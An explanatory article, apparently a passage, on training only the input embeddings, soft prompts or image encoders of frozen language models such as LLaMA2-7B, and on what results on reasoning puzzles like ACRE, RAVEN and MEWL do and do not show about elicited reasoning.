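# Tuning only the input embeddings of a frozen language model to improve reasoning: what the method changes and what it does not show

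## How a language model takes in text, and which parts of its input can be trained

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing. People who want it to do one job well often train it a little further on examples of that job, usually by changing the network's internal weights. A narrower option is to freeze the internal layers, which means leaving them unchanged, and train only the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent the text as it enters the network.

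This narrow change has a large effect on some reasoning tests. In *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?*, Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2025) trained only a model's input vectors and raised its results on certain puzzles from no better than guessing to close to perfect. The frozen layers may have been able to do the reasoning all along if given the puzzle in a more suitable form. Or the new vectors may store what was learned from the training examples, which would be of no use on a different puzzle that calls for the same reasoning. Researchers disagree about which explanation is right, and the disagreement depends a good deal on what exactly the training changes.

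### One puzzle, from text to answer

Some of the puzzles come from ACRE, a test of causal reasoning in which certain objects turn on a light and others do not. In a short text version from Yun and colleagues, a brown cube turns the light on, a yellow sphere leaves it off, and a brown cube together with a blue cylinder turns it on. What happens with the blue cylinder alone? The right answer is "unknown", because the brown cube is enough to explain the third observation.

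Suppose the model is LLaMA2-7B, the open model with about 7 billion parameters (trainable numbers) in their experiments. Software first cuts the puzzle into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 32,000. Every token has an index, and the index picks out one row of the embedding table, a matrix $E$ with 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns. If the token at position $i$ has index $t_i$, the vector that enters the network there is

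$$x_i = E[t_i].$$

The embedding step gives the token for "blue" the same vector in the third observation as in the final question, regardless of the surrounding tokens. All processing that depends on context happens later, in the transformer blocks, of which LLaMA2-7B has 32.

The block design goes back to Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward layer, which works on every position separately. The attention layer multiplies each position's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, its output is

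$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The product $QK^{\top}$ holds a score for every pair of positions. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls, and the softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. Every position then receives a weighted average of the values. In models that generate text, a mask sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity, so a token can draw only on itself and what came before it. A block runs several of these computations side by side, and each layer adds its result to the vector it received.

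After the last block, the output layer multiplies the vector at the final position, $h$, by a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ with one row per vocabulary token, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_{\text{out}}\,h).$$

If the model solves the puzzle, "unknown" comes out ahead of "on" and "off".

Changing a token's input embedding can change what the frozen layers compute. The query and key matrices are fixed after training, but the model multiplies them by the incoming vectors to produce queries and keys, so these depend on the input. If the embedding row for "cylinder" changes, so do the attention scores between that token and every later one, and the value it passes on.

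### How frozen layers pass the error back

Training needs a measure of error. For a puzzle with a known answer the loss is $\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{correct answer})$, which is large when the model gives the right answer a small probability. Backpropagation then applies the chain rule from the output layer down to the input. With $h^{(j)}$ for the vectors that leave block $j$, and $n$ blocks in all,

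$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h^{(n)}}\cdot\frac{\partial h^{(n)}}{\partial h^{(n-1)}}\cdots\frac{\partial h^{(1)}}{\partial x_i}.$$

The frozen weights appear in all the middle factors. Freezing them only means that the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, does not change them. It moves the input vectors slightly against the gradient after each batch of puzzles, for thousands of steps.

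The frozen blocks affect the trained vectors because they determine which changes to the input lower the loss. The correct answers affect them too, because training puts information from every labelled example into the vectors. A trained input is therefore quite unlike a better-worded question, which a person could write without seeing the answers.

### Three places to train

The most direct choice is the embedding table itself. Embedding-table tuning looks for

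$$\min_{E}\ \sum_{(t,\,y)} -\log p_{\phi}\big(y \mid E[t_1],\dots,E[t_n]\big),$$

where $y$ is the correct answer to the puzzle with tokens $t$, and $\phi$ stands for all the other weights, which stay fixed. Yun and colleagues ran this for up to 50 passes through the training data, stopping early when the score on held-out validation puzzles called for it.

Most of the table gets no training signal at all. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, worked out the gradients for an older kind of language model, and the same logic holds here: the gradient for a row is zero unless its token occurs in the input. A row whose token occurs five times gets the sum of five contributions. The ACRE texts use a small stock of colours, shapes and materials, so training on them concentrates on a small set of rows. (AdamW, the optimizer in these experiments, can also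 shrink every row slightly through its weight decay term, so the others may drift a little.)

A soft prompt leaves the table alone and puts extra vectors in front of the text. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, write the embedded text as a matrix $X_e$ with $n$ rows, one per token, and the prompt as a matrix $P_e$ with $p$ rows of the same length $e$. The model receives

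$$[P_e; X_e] \in \mathbb{R}^{(p+n)\times e},$$

and training updates $P_e$ only. An ordinary written prompt has to use rows that exist in the table, whereas a soft prompt's vectors can lie anywhere in the space. On the other hand "cube" and "cylinder" keep their old embeddings, and the prompt can influence them only through attention.

The third place is an encoder that turns images into input vectors. In the picture version of ACRE, Yun and colleagues replaced each written description with the output of a small vision transformer, a network that applies attention to patches of an image, followed by a linear projection to the length of a token embedding:

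$$x_{\text{image}} = W_{\text{proj}}\,\text{ViT}_{\theta}(\text{image}).$$

They trained $\theta$ and $W_{\text{proj}}$ from scratch and froze both the transformer blocks and the embedding table. The vision transformer had two layers and used vectors of length 768.

Unlike an embedding table, which gives a token the same vector in every context, an encoder has its own attention layers and can process its input before the language model receives anything. The set-up limits how much of the puzzle the encoder can solve, because it handles each picture separately, so any comparison between the observations has to take place in the language model.

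### Prefix-tuning and LoRA

Two related methods reach further into the network. Prefix-tuning, which Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, introduced, also puts trained vectors ahead of the text, but does so at every layer. With $h_i$ for the activations of all layers at position $i$, and $z_i$ for the token there,

$$h_i = \begin{cases} P_\theta[i,:] & \text{if } i \text{ is a prefix position,}\\ \text{LM}_\phi(z_i, h_{<i}) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

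With a soft prompt, the frozen blocks compute everything above the input layer. Prefix-tuning replaces those intermediate results with trained numbers, which makes it more expressive, though there are limits to what either method can make a frozen model do.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, changes the weights inside the blocks. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, keep a weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and add a trained correction, the product of two thin matrices $B$ and $A$:

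$$h = W_0x + BAx.$$

The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$, and is often as small as 4 or 8. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original. Yun and colleagues use LoRA as the comparison in their experiments to estimate how well the model could do if training could change its processing.

The methods differ in size by more than a factor of a thousand. For LLaMA2-7B:

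| What training changes | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt of 20 vectors | 20 × 4,096 | 81,920 |
| Prefix of 20 positions at all 32 layers | 32 × 20 × 4,096 | about 2.6 million |
| LoRA of rank 8 on the query and value matrices | 2 × 64 × 4,096 × 8 | about 4.2 million |
| Embedding table | 32,000 × 4,096 | about 131 million |

The embedding table is about 2% of the model, but it is 1,600 times the size of the soft prompt and about 31 times the size of this LoRA. Tuning only the embeddings is therefore not a small intervention compared with other methods that train few parameters. A narrow task, however, can use only part of the table. If a set of puzzles contained 100 different tokens, gradients would reach 100 × 4,096 = 409,600 numbers, which is five times the size of the soft prompt.

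The input table and output matrix make up a larger share of small models. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that together they hold over 73% of the parameters in Pythia 70M, a research model with 70 million parameters, and about 9% in the 2.8-billion-parameter version. Training the input table of Pythia 70M would mean training more than a third of the network.

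### What happens to the model's other uses

A soft prompt leaves the model unchanged, so removing the prompt restores the original behavior exactly. Lester and colleagues presented this as an advantage, since one frozen copy can serve many tasks at once, with a different prompt attached to each request. The prompt does take up some of the positions available for text.

While an edited table is in place, by contrast, its changes apply wherever the edited tokens appear. Tuning on ACRE changes the rows for "brown", "cube" and "light", and the model then uses the new row for "brown" even in a recipe for brown bread. The training loss covers only the puzzles, so nothing in it protects the words' other uses. One can save the old rows and restore them later, or load a separate table for each task. Hu and colleagues point out that LoRA allows something similar, since one can merge $BA$ into the weights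 and later subtract it.

Some models use one matrix for both the embedding table and the output layer (weight tying), so tuning the table also changes how the model scores possible answers. Press and Wolf show that each row of the output matrix receives a gradient update at every step, proportional to $p_k - 1$ for the correct token and to $p_k$ for any other token $k$, where $p_k$ is the probability the model gave it. When the matrix is shared, every row of the embedding table therefore changes, whether or not its token occurred in the puzzle. Training can also raise the score of "unknown" directly, without changing how the model's blocks process the cubes and cylinders.

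LLaMA2-7B has separate input and output matrices, so sharing does not affect Yun and colleagues' results. It could easily affect someone trying to repeat them on a smaller, newer model. Lopardo and colleagues report that Qwen3 models share one matrix up to 4 billion parameters and have separate ones from 8 billion upward. They also list Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 as having separate matrices. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 as models that share. To change only the input embeddings of a model that shares its matrix, an experimenter has to give the output layer its own copy first.

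### Where the methods came from

The idea of giving a fixed network a new task through its input alone came from security research on image classifiers. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) used six networks trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories to count squares instead. They put small pictures of squares in the middle of a large trained frame, which was the same for every picture. They assigned the first ten categories to the numbers one to ten, so the category for one kind of animal meant "three squares". The networks counted the squares correctly between 97.6% and 99.99% of the time.

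They also explained why this needs a nonlinear network. In a linear model with data $\tilde{x}$ and added input $\theta$, the output is $v_{\tilde{x}}^{\top}\tilde{x} + v_{\theta}^{\top}\theta$. The second term is the same for all data, so it can favour one answer over another but cannot change how the model treats the data. Soft prompts are also added inputs, so they can change this treatment only through the nonlinear steps in attention and the feed-forward layers. Editing the embedding table does not have this restriction, because it changes the vectors of the data themselves. Even a model that only adds up one score per word could learn to classify texts by adjusting those scores, which would not ordinarily be called reasoning.

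A trained frame is a sum of continuous values, and *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (2018) observes that the technique works only on networks whose input is continuous. Words are discrete, so the technique can't be applied directly to text. Soft prompts avoid this problem because they are added after the table lookup, which has already turned the text into vectors.

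Lester and colleagues tested soft prompts on T5, a family of Google language models, using SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. Small models did clearly worse with a soft prompt than with full retraining. At 11 billion parameters, the two methods did about equally well, although the soft prompt had over 20,000 times fewer task-specific parameters. Even a single trained vector gave strong results at that size.

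This success did not carry over to every kind of input. An, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Input-Tuning*, looked at tasks whose input differs from ordinary English prose, such as turning a restaurant's data fields into a sentence. When they rewrote the fields by hand to look more like English, soft prompts came closer to full retraining, and when they translated parts of them into French, soft prompts fell further behind. Their remedy adds a small trained module that adjusts each token's embedding $x_i$:

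$$\mathcal{T}(x_i) = x_i + \sigma(x_iW_1)W_2,$$

where $\sigma$ sets negative numbers to zero and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are trained matrices. On the restaurant task, with the 770-million-parameter T5, the score for overlap with human-written sentences rose from 64.5 with a soft prompt alone to 68.7 with the module added, against 68.1 for full retraining. Moving the plain soft prompt to the 11-billion-parameter T5 had brought it only to 65.6.

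Input-tuning is the method most similar to embedding-table tuning. Its module processes each token separately, so one could compute its output for the whole vocabulary in advance and store the result as a new table. Unlike in embedding-table tuning, the same function changes every row, so tokens absent from the training data change too. An and colleagues chose to process tokens separately because a module that processed whole sequences might solve the task with little contribution from the frozen model.

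*Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models*, a survey by Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), sorts methods by whether they put information about the task in the weights, in a written prompt, or in embeddings supplied to the model. It classes LoRA as weight-based and soft prompts as embedding-based, on the grounds that weights define transformations while embeddings are the inputs and outputs of those transformations. The survey also collects scores for Llama-3.1-8B on Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. LoRA scored 60.4 with 3.4 million trained parameters, and a soft prompt scored 33.5 with 81,920. The soft prompt's score was lower than the 47.2 the same model reached with ten worked examples in its prompt and no training.

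Embedding-table tuning doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because the table is a weight matrix but its rows are the vectors that the first block takes in. Park and colleagues classify a similar method, which combines a soft prompt with low-rank changes to the word embeddings, as weight-based. Yun and colleagues lean towards the input side, comparing table tuning to changing the format of a system's input while the system stays the same, though they acknowledge that the tuned embeddings might also encode some task-specific processing.

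## Reasoning puzzles with a tuned embedding table or image encoder

Yun and colleagues took most of their puzzles from *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (Gendron, Witbrock and colleagues, 2023). That paper collected seven sets of puzzles in which a model has to find a rule in a few examples and apply it to a new case. Most of the models tested, which ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, did badly. The results were much better in the paper's fine-tuning experiments, most of which are in an appendix.

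### One ACRE puzzle and one RAVEN puzzle

An ACRE puzzle in this benchmark gives six observations. A cyan rubber cylinder turns the light on, and a gray rubber cube leaves it off. Together they turn it on. A blue metal cube leaves it off, and so does a gray rubber cylinder next to a gray metal cube. Finally, a red metal sphere and a yellow rubber cube turn it on together. The question is whether the red metal sphere turns the light on by itself. The answer is "undetermined", because either object in the last pair could have turned it on.

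RAVEN imitates Raven's matrices, an old intelligence test in which a three-by-three grid of shapes lacks its last entry. Gendron and colleagues replaced each picture with a sentence. In their sample puzzle the top row has a large, a medium and a huge lime square. The middle row has a huge, a large and a medium yellow circle, and the bottom row has a medium and a huge white hexagon. Every row uses the same three sizes, so a large white hexagon completes the grid. The model gets eight options, lettered A to H, and has to return the right letter. (Each wrong option is one change away from the right one, which gives away more than it should.)

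In pointer-value retrieval, or PVR, the first number in a list gives the position of the answer among the numbers after it, counting from zero. For a list that begins 3, 4, 9, 7, 1, the answer is 1. In ARC, the Abstract Reasoning Challenge, the task is to predict the colored grid that a hidden transformation would produce. The model receives each grid as an array of integers, and the average ARC prompt is nearly 1,600 words long, compared with 174 for text ACRE.

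GPT-4 was the best model overall when tested zero-shot, without training on the puzzles. It got 69.7% on multiple-choice text RAVEN, 27.2% on text ACRE, 17.7% on PVR and 11.9% on ARC. LLaMA2-7B got 2.6%, 1.4%, 0.0% and 0.5%, respectively.

Several of these scores are worse than guessing, which would give 33.3% on ACRE. The models write free text and a program searches it for an answer, so a model that rambles gets no credit. The first LLaMA often ignored the question and made up further examples. GPT-2 gave the same reply to every ACRE puzzle in text form and scored 37.1%, ahead of GPT-4, which very often replied that it could not answer. The scoring counted such replies as "undetermined". The ACRE scores therefore partly reflect how a model tends to respond.

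Gendron and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion, with some evidence for it. They suggested that language models of this kind lack something fundamental for abstract reasoning. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not help, and GPT-4's score on RAVEN fell from 69.7% to 59.6%. When they asked for a Python program instead of an answer, the programs almost always ran but computed the wrong thing. On one PVR puzzle, GPT-4 and two other OpenAI models each wrote a function that returns the most common number in the list, although some of the examples ruled this out. In their view, the models understood the task but failed to recognize new patterns.

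### What ordinary fine-tuning had already achieved

The paper's results give little support to the claim in its introduction that existing tuning techniques do not help with abstract reasoning. Gendron and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B with LoRA for three passes through each training set. Accuracy rose to 99.7% on text ACRE and 97.7% on text RAVEN. It reached 72.8% on PVR, which had 1,000 training puzzles compared with 24,000 for ACRE, and 1.0% on ARC, which has only about 400.

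They did not take the high scores as evidence of reasoning, because training and test puzzles from the same source may share patterns unrelated to the intended rule. To check, they altered the test puzzles. The ACRE model scored 100.0% on combinations of color, shape and material that were not in its training data, and 99.4% when the light was on in four observations instead of three. The RAVEN model did much worse on new layouts, scoring 55.7% when each picture had four figures and 53.6% when each had a small figure inside a large one. Both scores were still more than four times chance.

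On the altered version of PVR, where the answer was the last digit of the sum of two neighboring numbers, the tuned model's accuracy fell to 9.8%, about what guessing a digit would give. Every PVR training puzzle used the same rule, so the model could learn that rule in training and ignore the examples in the prompt, which may explain the drop. A high PVR score after tuning is therefore poor evidence that a model can infer a rule from examples. ACRE is a better test because different objects turn on the light in each puzzle, so the model has to use the observations.

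Training did not help every model. RoBERTa-large, a smaller model that chooses among given options, got only 37.0% on text ACRE after ten passes through the training data. The low score may be due more to the training than to the model, since the learning rate (the size of each training step) was $5 \times 10^{-4}$, more than ten times what people normally use to fine-tune RoBERTa-large.

Researchers already knew in 2023 that LLaMA2-7B could learn ACRE and RAVEN if training changed its blocks. Yun and colleagues found that it can also learn them with its blocks frozen.

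### The replication, and how much the scoring matters

They first repeated the untuned tests on the chat version of LLaMA2-7B. The table lists their scores beside the original scores and the LoRA results from the 2023 paper.

| Puzzle set | Chance | Untuned, original | Untuned, replication | LoRA, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | near 0% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| PVR | about 10% | 0.0% | 21.8% | 72.8% |
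| ACRE, text | 33.3% | 1.4% | 26.4% | 99.7% |
| RAVEN, text, multiple choice | 12.5% | 2.6% | 12.9% | 97.7% |

Yun and colleagues agree with the original paper that these untuned scores are poor. But the PVR score rose from zero to 21.8% without any training, which they attribute to the parser, the program that extracts an answer from the model's text. The original paper contains a similar discrepancy. Untuned LLaMA2-7B scores 1.4% on text ACRE in the main results and 24.6% in the fine-tuning appendix.

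GPT-4 is a more striking case because it scored 27.2% on text ACRE but 66.4% in the results of Yun and colleagues, who list it as a baseline that reads captions of the ACRE pictures. Nobody trained GPT-4 on ACRE in between. The prompts differ, and the scoring and the version of GPT-4 may differ too, so we can't tell which of these caused the gap. Still, a gap of 39 points suggests that much of GPT-4's failure on this test in 2023 was not due to poor reasoning about the light.

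The same explanation works less well for LLaMA2-7B. If tuning only taught the model to write "on", "off" or "undetermined", a guessing model would rise to about a third on ACRE and stay at an eighth on RAVEN. A near-perfect score means that either the model was already solving the puzzles but giving its answers in the wrong format, or the training did more than fix the format.

### Training only the table

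Yun and colleagues tuned the embedding table on four puzzle sets, ARC, PVR, text ACRE and multiple-choice text RAVEN, and trained LoRA on the same four for comparison. Their chart of the results shows that the models with LoRA solved text ACRE and text RAVEN perfectly, and that the models with a tuned table did about as well. Both methods scored low on ARC. Three quarters of the ARC puzzles run to more than 2,000 tokens before the answer starts, and Yun and colleagues attribute the low scores to this length and to the difficulty of the puzzles. Since LoRA did not solve ARC either, the ARC result is weak evidence about whether training the table is enough. The ACRE and RAVEN results are also limited evidence, because a test on which both methods come close to 100% is too easy to show a difference between them.

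A tuned embedding table cannot store the answers to ACRE puzzles. The row for "cyan" is the same in every puzzle, but a cyan cylinder turns on the light in some puzzles and not in others. The model has to compare the observations in each puzzle, and this comparison can only happen in the frozen blocks. So the blocks of LLaMA2-7B can evidently carry out something like the ACRE inference when they get the right vectors. This supports elicitation, the view that tuning brings out an ability the model already has.

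However, showing that the frozen blocks can carry out a computation does not show that they ever did so on ordinary text. Training used thousands of puzzles with known answers to find vectors that make the blocks produce the right output, and it could have found a way of using the blocks that did not arise in pretraining.

Tuning the embedding table on ACRE puzzles also combines a soft prompt with new vectors for the colors and shapes. Each prompt opens with the same instruction, which tells the model it is a helpful assistant that determines whether the objects will activate the light. Some of these words, such as "determines", appear nowhere else in the puzzle, so training can change their rows freely without affecting the descriptions of the objects. Because the words are in the same place every time, their rows work just like a soft prompt. Holding either these rows or the color and shape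 rows fixed would show which of them matters, but Yun and colleagues do not describe such an experiment.

An embedding table tuned on one RAVEN layout was tested on other layouts to see whether it helps there. A control with shuffled labels suggests that most of the help comes from familiarity with the words.

### Pictures instead of words

The image experiments train only the image encoder. For ACRE, the encoder made 20 passes through 24,000 training sequences. The other test, MEWL, measures word learning. The model sees six pictures paired with made-up words and must choose which of five utterances fits a seventh picture. MEWL has nine parts with 600 training puzzles each, and the encoder made 40 passes through the training data.

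Yun and colleagues gave the encoder one of three inputs: the whole picture, a separate crop of each object, or a code listing each object's color, shape, material and position. Using crops requires that the objects have already been found, and using codes requires that their properties have also been identified without error. For the codes, they tried both a linear encoder and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that can also compute nonlinear functions of its input.

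As a baseline, the untuned LLaMA2-7B received a written caption of each picture. The scores below are percentages, and chance is 33.3% on ACRE and 20% on MEWL.

| Test | Captions, no training | Whole pictures | Cropped objects | Codes, linear | Codes, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE, same kind as training | 26.4 | 75.8 | 95.5 | 91.0 | 98.3 |
| ACRE, new combinations | 26.1 | 77.7 | 97.5 | 94.9 | 99.5 |
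| ACRE, more observations with light on | 29.9 | 71.7 | 86.5 | 86.8 | 84.6 |
| MEWL, object | 73.8 | 26.2 | 96.8 | 98.0 | 98.8 |
| MEWL, number | 21.8 | 45.2 | 99.5 | 78.2 | 99.7 |
| MEWL, bootstrap | 29.5 | 31.8 | 87.0 | 35.0 | 91.3 |
| MEWL, composite | 35.2 | 32.7 | 50.4 | 42.5 | 71.3 |
| MEWL, relation | 19.2 | 19.8 | 17.3 | 18.0 | 16.2 |
| MEWL, pragmatic | 22.2 | 21.3 | 19.2 | 18.3 | 22.3 |
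| MEWL, average of all nine | 40.6 | 41.1 | 69.8 | 65.5 | 77.7 |

The large jump from 26.4% to 95.5% on ACRE is between a system with no labelled examples and one with thousands. The text experiments give a fairer comparison, and there a trained LLaMA2-7B also got close to 100%. The image experiments also show that the frozen blocks can compare the observations even when the vectors did not start out as words.

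BERT, a much smaller language model from 2018, averaged 68.3% on MEWL after fine-tuning on the captions, almost the same as the frozen model's 69.8% with cropped objects. But BERT got 99.8% on the pragmatic part, where the frozen model was at chance, and only 19.5% on the object part, where the frozen model got 96.8%.

Better vision did not fix the failures on the relation and pragmatic parts. Even with perfect codes, which include every object's position, the frozen model got 16.2% on relations and 22.3% on the pragmatic part. BERT's score shows that the captions contain enough information to solve the pragmatic puzzles, so the failure there comes from the frozen model or from the way the encoder presents the scene to it. Relations may be hard to learn from 600 examples, since BERT was near chance on them too.

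Yun and colleagues write that their image models outperform most specialized systems on ACRE, and they name IV-CL and LRR, both pretrained on video. Their own figures only partly support this. LRR scored higher than their models on both splits, with 98.2% on new combinations and 99.2% on the split with more lights on. IV-CL scored lower on new combinations but higher with more lights on, at 92.6% against their 86.5%.

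That split is the hardest for the frozen model. It differs from the training puzzles only in how often the light is on, yet accuracy fell by 9 points with crops and by almost 14 with the MLP codes. Poor vision can't explain the drop, because the codes are perfect. The LoRA model of Gendron and colleagues lost almost nothing on the text version of the same split. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion, but one would expect such a drop if the encoder had partly adapted to the statistics of the training set.

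### How much of the work the encoder does

Replacing the crops with whole pictures lowered the average on ACRE from 93.2% to 75.1%. The average on MEWL fell from 69.8% to 41.1%, which is no better than captions without any training. The score for recognizing colors was unaffected, at 99.8%, but the score for learning a word for an object dropped from 96.8% to 26.2%. Yun and colleagues conclude that the frozen blocks need information separated by object, and acknowledge that such a design has to suit the task.

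The same result may also reflect a weak encoder. It had only two layers and was trained on a few thousand puzzles, and when given whole pictures, it also had to learn from scratch to find the objects. A large pretrained vision model might have managed this. Under either interpretation, someone had to do part of the task before the language model received any input.

The two columns for codes are perhaps the most revealing part of the table, because both encoders receive the same perfect description of the scene and the language model is the same. On the bootstrap puzzles, where known words help with learning new ones, the linear encoder scored 35.0% and the MLP scored 91.3%. The MLP was also ahead by 29 points on composite puzzles and by 21 on number puzzles.

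If the frozen model only needed the facts in a format it could read, one might have expected a linear encoder to be enough. A linear encoder builds the vector for a blue metal cube by adding the vectors for "blue", "metal" and "cube". An MLP can give the blue metal cube a vector unrelated to those for other blue things. That might still count as formatting, but it depends on combinations of properties and is learned by training for correct answers. This makes it harder to draw a line between presenting the input well and beginning to solve the task. The embedding table can't encode combinations this way for text, because it gives each word of a description its own vector.

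### Earlier tests with frozen GPT-2

Yun and colleagues expected the image experiments to work because of an earlier result. In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) froze the attention and feed-forward layers of GPT-2 and tested it on seven tasks unrelated to language, including recalling bit strings, evaluating nested list operations (ListOps), recognizing photographs and classifying proteins by fold. The frozen model did about as well as transformers that they or others had fully trained on each task. With 36 layers, it scored 72.1% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, compared with 70.3% for the fully trained model.

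Lu and colleagues trained the output layer, the position embeddings and the layer norms (which rescale the vectors inside each block) along with the input layer, so their results don't isolate the effect of tuning the input. These additional parts made up less than 0.1% of the network, but the layer norms accounted for most of the improvement. On CIFAR-10 with the 12-layer model, training only the output layer gave 25% accuracy. Also training the layer norms raised this to 54%, then adding the input layer raised it to 60% and adding the position embeddings raised it to 68%. On ListOps, training the input layer added nothing once the layer norms were trained.

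The closest thing to an input-only test is a CIFAR-10 run that trained only the input and output layers and reached 61.5% accuracy. The same procedure with randomly initialized frozen blocks reached 55.0%, so the language training added 6.5 points, and most of the accuracy did not depend on it.

In the XOR task, the model receives two five-bit strings and must report, for each position, whether the bits differ. After training, attention in the frozen layers concentrated on the two bits needed for each answer. This is expected because queries and keys depend on the input, so tuning the input can change where frozen layers attend. But a network with random frozen layers also solved the task perfectly, with a fainter version of the same pattern, so a perfect score does not show that pretraining supplied the skill.

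### The learning-rate problem

Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, repeated four of these tasks and found that the comparison with full training had been unfair. Lu and colleagues had used a learning rate of 0.001 for nearly everything, which suited the frozen models but was almost high enough to make training break down for the fully trained ones. Rothermel and colleagues tried rates from 0.000001 to 0.01, picked the best for each model on validation data, and ran everything three times.

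| Model | ListOps | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, one pixel at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random blocks, frozen | 38.9% | 98.0% | 61.8% | 44.2% |
| Pretrained blocks, frozen | 46.1% | 98.5% | 66.3% | 54.7% |
| Random start, all trained | 57.6% | 98.7% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| Pretrained start, all trained | 56.3% | 99.0% | 77.7% | 67.8% |

Full training now won on all four tasks, by more than 10 points on ListOps and ordinary CIFAR-10. On ListOps, the four models ranked in a different order at each learning rate they tried between 0.00001 and 0.001. They also found that the original ListOps data could not be solved properly, because the software cut sequences of up to 2,000 tokens down to 512 and left out the closing brackets.

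Pretrained frozen blocks beat random frozen blocks on every task, which supports the smaller claim that a language model's pretrained layers help with pixels and list operations. The benefit is not large enough to make up for leaving those layers untrained.

The same lesson applies to any comparison between tuning the input and tuning the blocks. Whether a result "on par with LoRA" is meaningful depends on how much effort went into training each method. Undertrained LoRA is not a serious concern for text ACRE and RAVEN, where its scores could not have been much higher, but it might be for PVR, where they leave a lot of room for improvement.

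### A frozen model that could not reason about sound

Some frozen language models do not do well with a trained input. In *Mellow*, Deshmukh, Dixit and colleagues (2025) built a small model that answers questions about audio recordings. An audio encoder turns the recording into vectors, and a mapper converts them into inputs for SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. In one set of experiments, they froze SmolLM2 and trained only the mapper. They call this prefix-tuning, but it adds vectors only at the input, unlike Li and Liang's method of that name.

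In the reasoning test, the model gets a recording and a sentence and must decide whether the sentence is definitely true, possibly true or false. With SmolLM2 frozen, accuracy on the two versions of the test was 33.4% and 31.7%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With SmolLM2 fully trained, it was 92.0% and 90.9%, and a small LoRA reached 79.3% and 84.2%. On MMAU, a broader multiple-choice test of audio understanding, the frozen model got 28.6%, barely above the 26.0% for guessing, and the trained one got 46.3%.

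Two differences may explain why this failed when the ACRE encoder succeeded. First, SmolLM2 is about fifty times smaller than LLaMA2-7B, and soft prompts are also known to work poorly on small models. Second, the trained module was much weaker, since Yun and colleagues trained a whole encoder, while this experiment trained a shallow mapper on top of a fixed one. When Deshmukh and colleagues tried a larger mapper, built from transformer layers, on a frozen GPT-2, one score rose from 32.1% to 43.9% and the other from 29.6% to 42.1%. They advise using a bigger mapper if the language model has to stay frozen.

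A further difference may matter more for the present question. The mapper had to serve captioning, yes-or-no questions, comparisons between recordings and the reasoning test all at once, with nearly a million training questions. It could not adapt its vectors to one task. Each ACRE or MEWL encoder had only a single benchmark to learn. If success depends on specializing the input in this way, that would fit task-specific adaptation better than elicitation. None of these experiments varies the number of tasks on its own, so for now this is a guess. (The paper also mentions only one peak learning rate, 0.001, so the frozen model may not have had its best chance.)

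### One model from 2023, and newer ones without tuning

The table-tuning and image results come almost entirely from LLaMA2-7B, a 2023 model. Yun and colleagues list this as a limitation and add that they used only one prompt template for each task. GPT-4's score on ACRE differed considerably between two papers, so a second template could well have changed the untuned scores. The tuned scores would be less affected, since training adapts the vectors to whatever template is used.

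Models have improved a lot since then, and the gap that tuning has to close may now be smaller. Old puzzles are a poor test of this because they may be in the training data. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A2RBench*, generated 1,054 new ones. A language model writes each rule as a Python function, along with a second function that undoes it, and the researchers keep the puzzle only if applying the rule and then undoing it returns the original input. One rule rearranges a list of 14 items by moving the item at position $i$ to position $3i \bmod 14$. The tested model gets a few examples and has to apply the rule to a new list, grid or cube.

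The best of 14 untuned models was Gemini 3 Pro with 40.9%, followed by GPT-5 with 39.0%. On a smaller selection of the puzzles, people got 68.5% and the best model 39.8%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers had released stronger ones by late 2026. The human score suggests that some puzzles are ambiguous. The check with two functions ensures that a rule has one right output for each input, but a puzzle's few examples can still fit more than one rule.

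Ma and colleagues also replaced every symbol in the puzzles with another, for instance 0 with "a" and 1 with "b", without changing the logic. GPT-5's score fell from 41.3% to 23.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell only from 34.2% to 32.5%. So the form of the input still makes a large difference to how well some recent models find a rule, and tuning the embeddings is supposed to exploit this effect. Nobody outside OpenAI can tune GPT-5's embedding table, because its weights are not public. Qwen3-32B's weights are public, and its score of 19.3% on the same puzzles leaves plenty of room for tuning to improve it.

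## Learned prompt vectors on mathematics and commonsense problems

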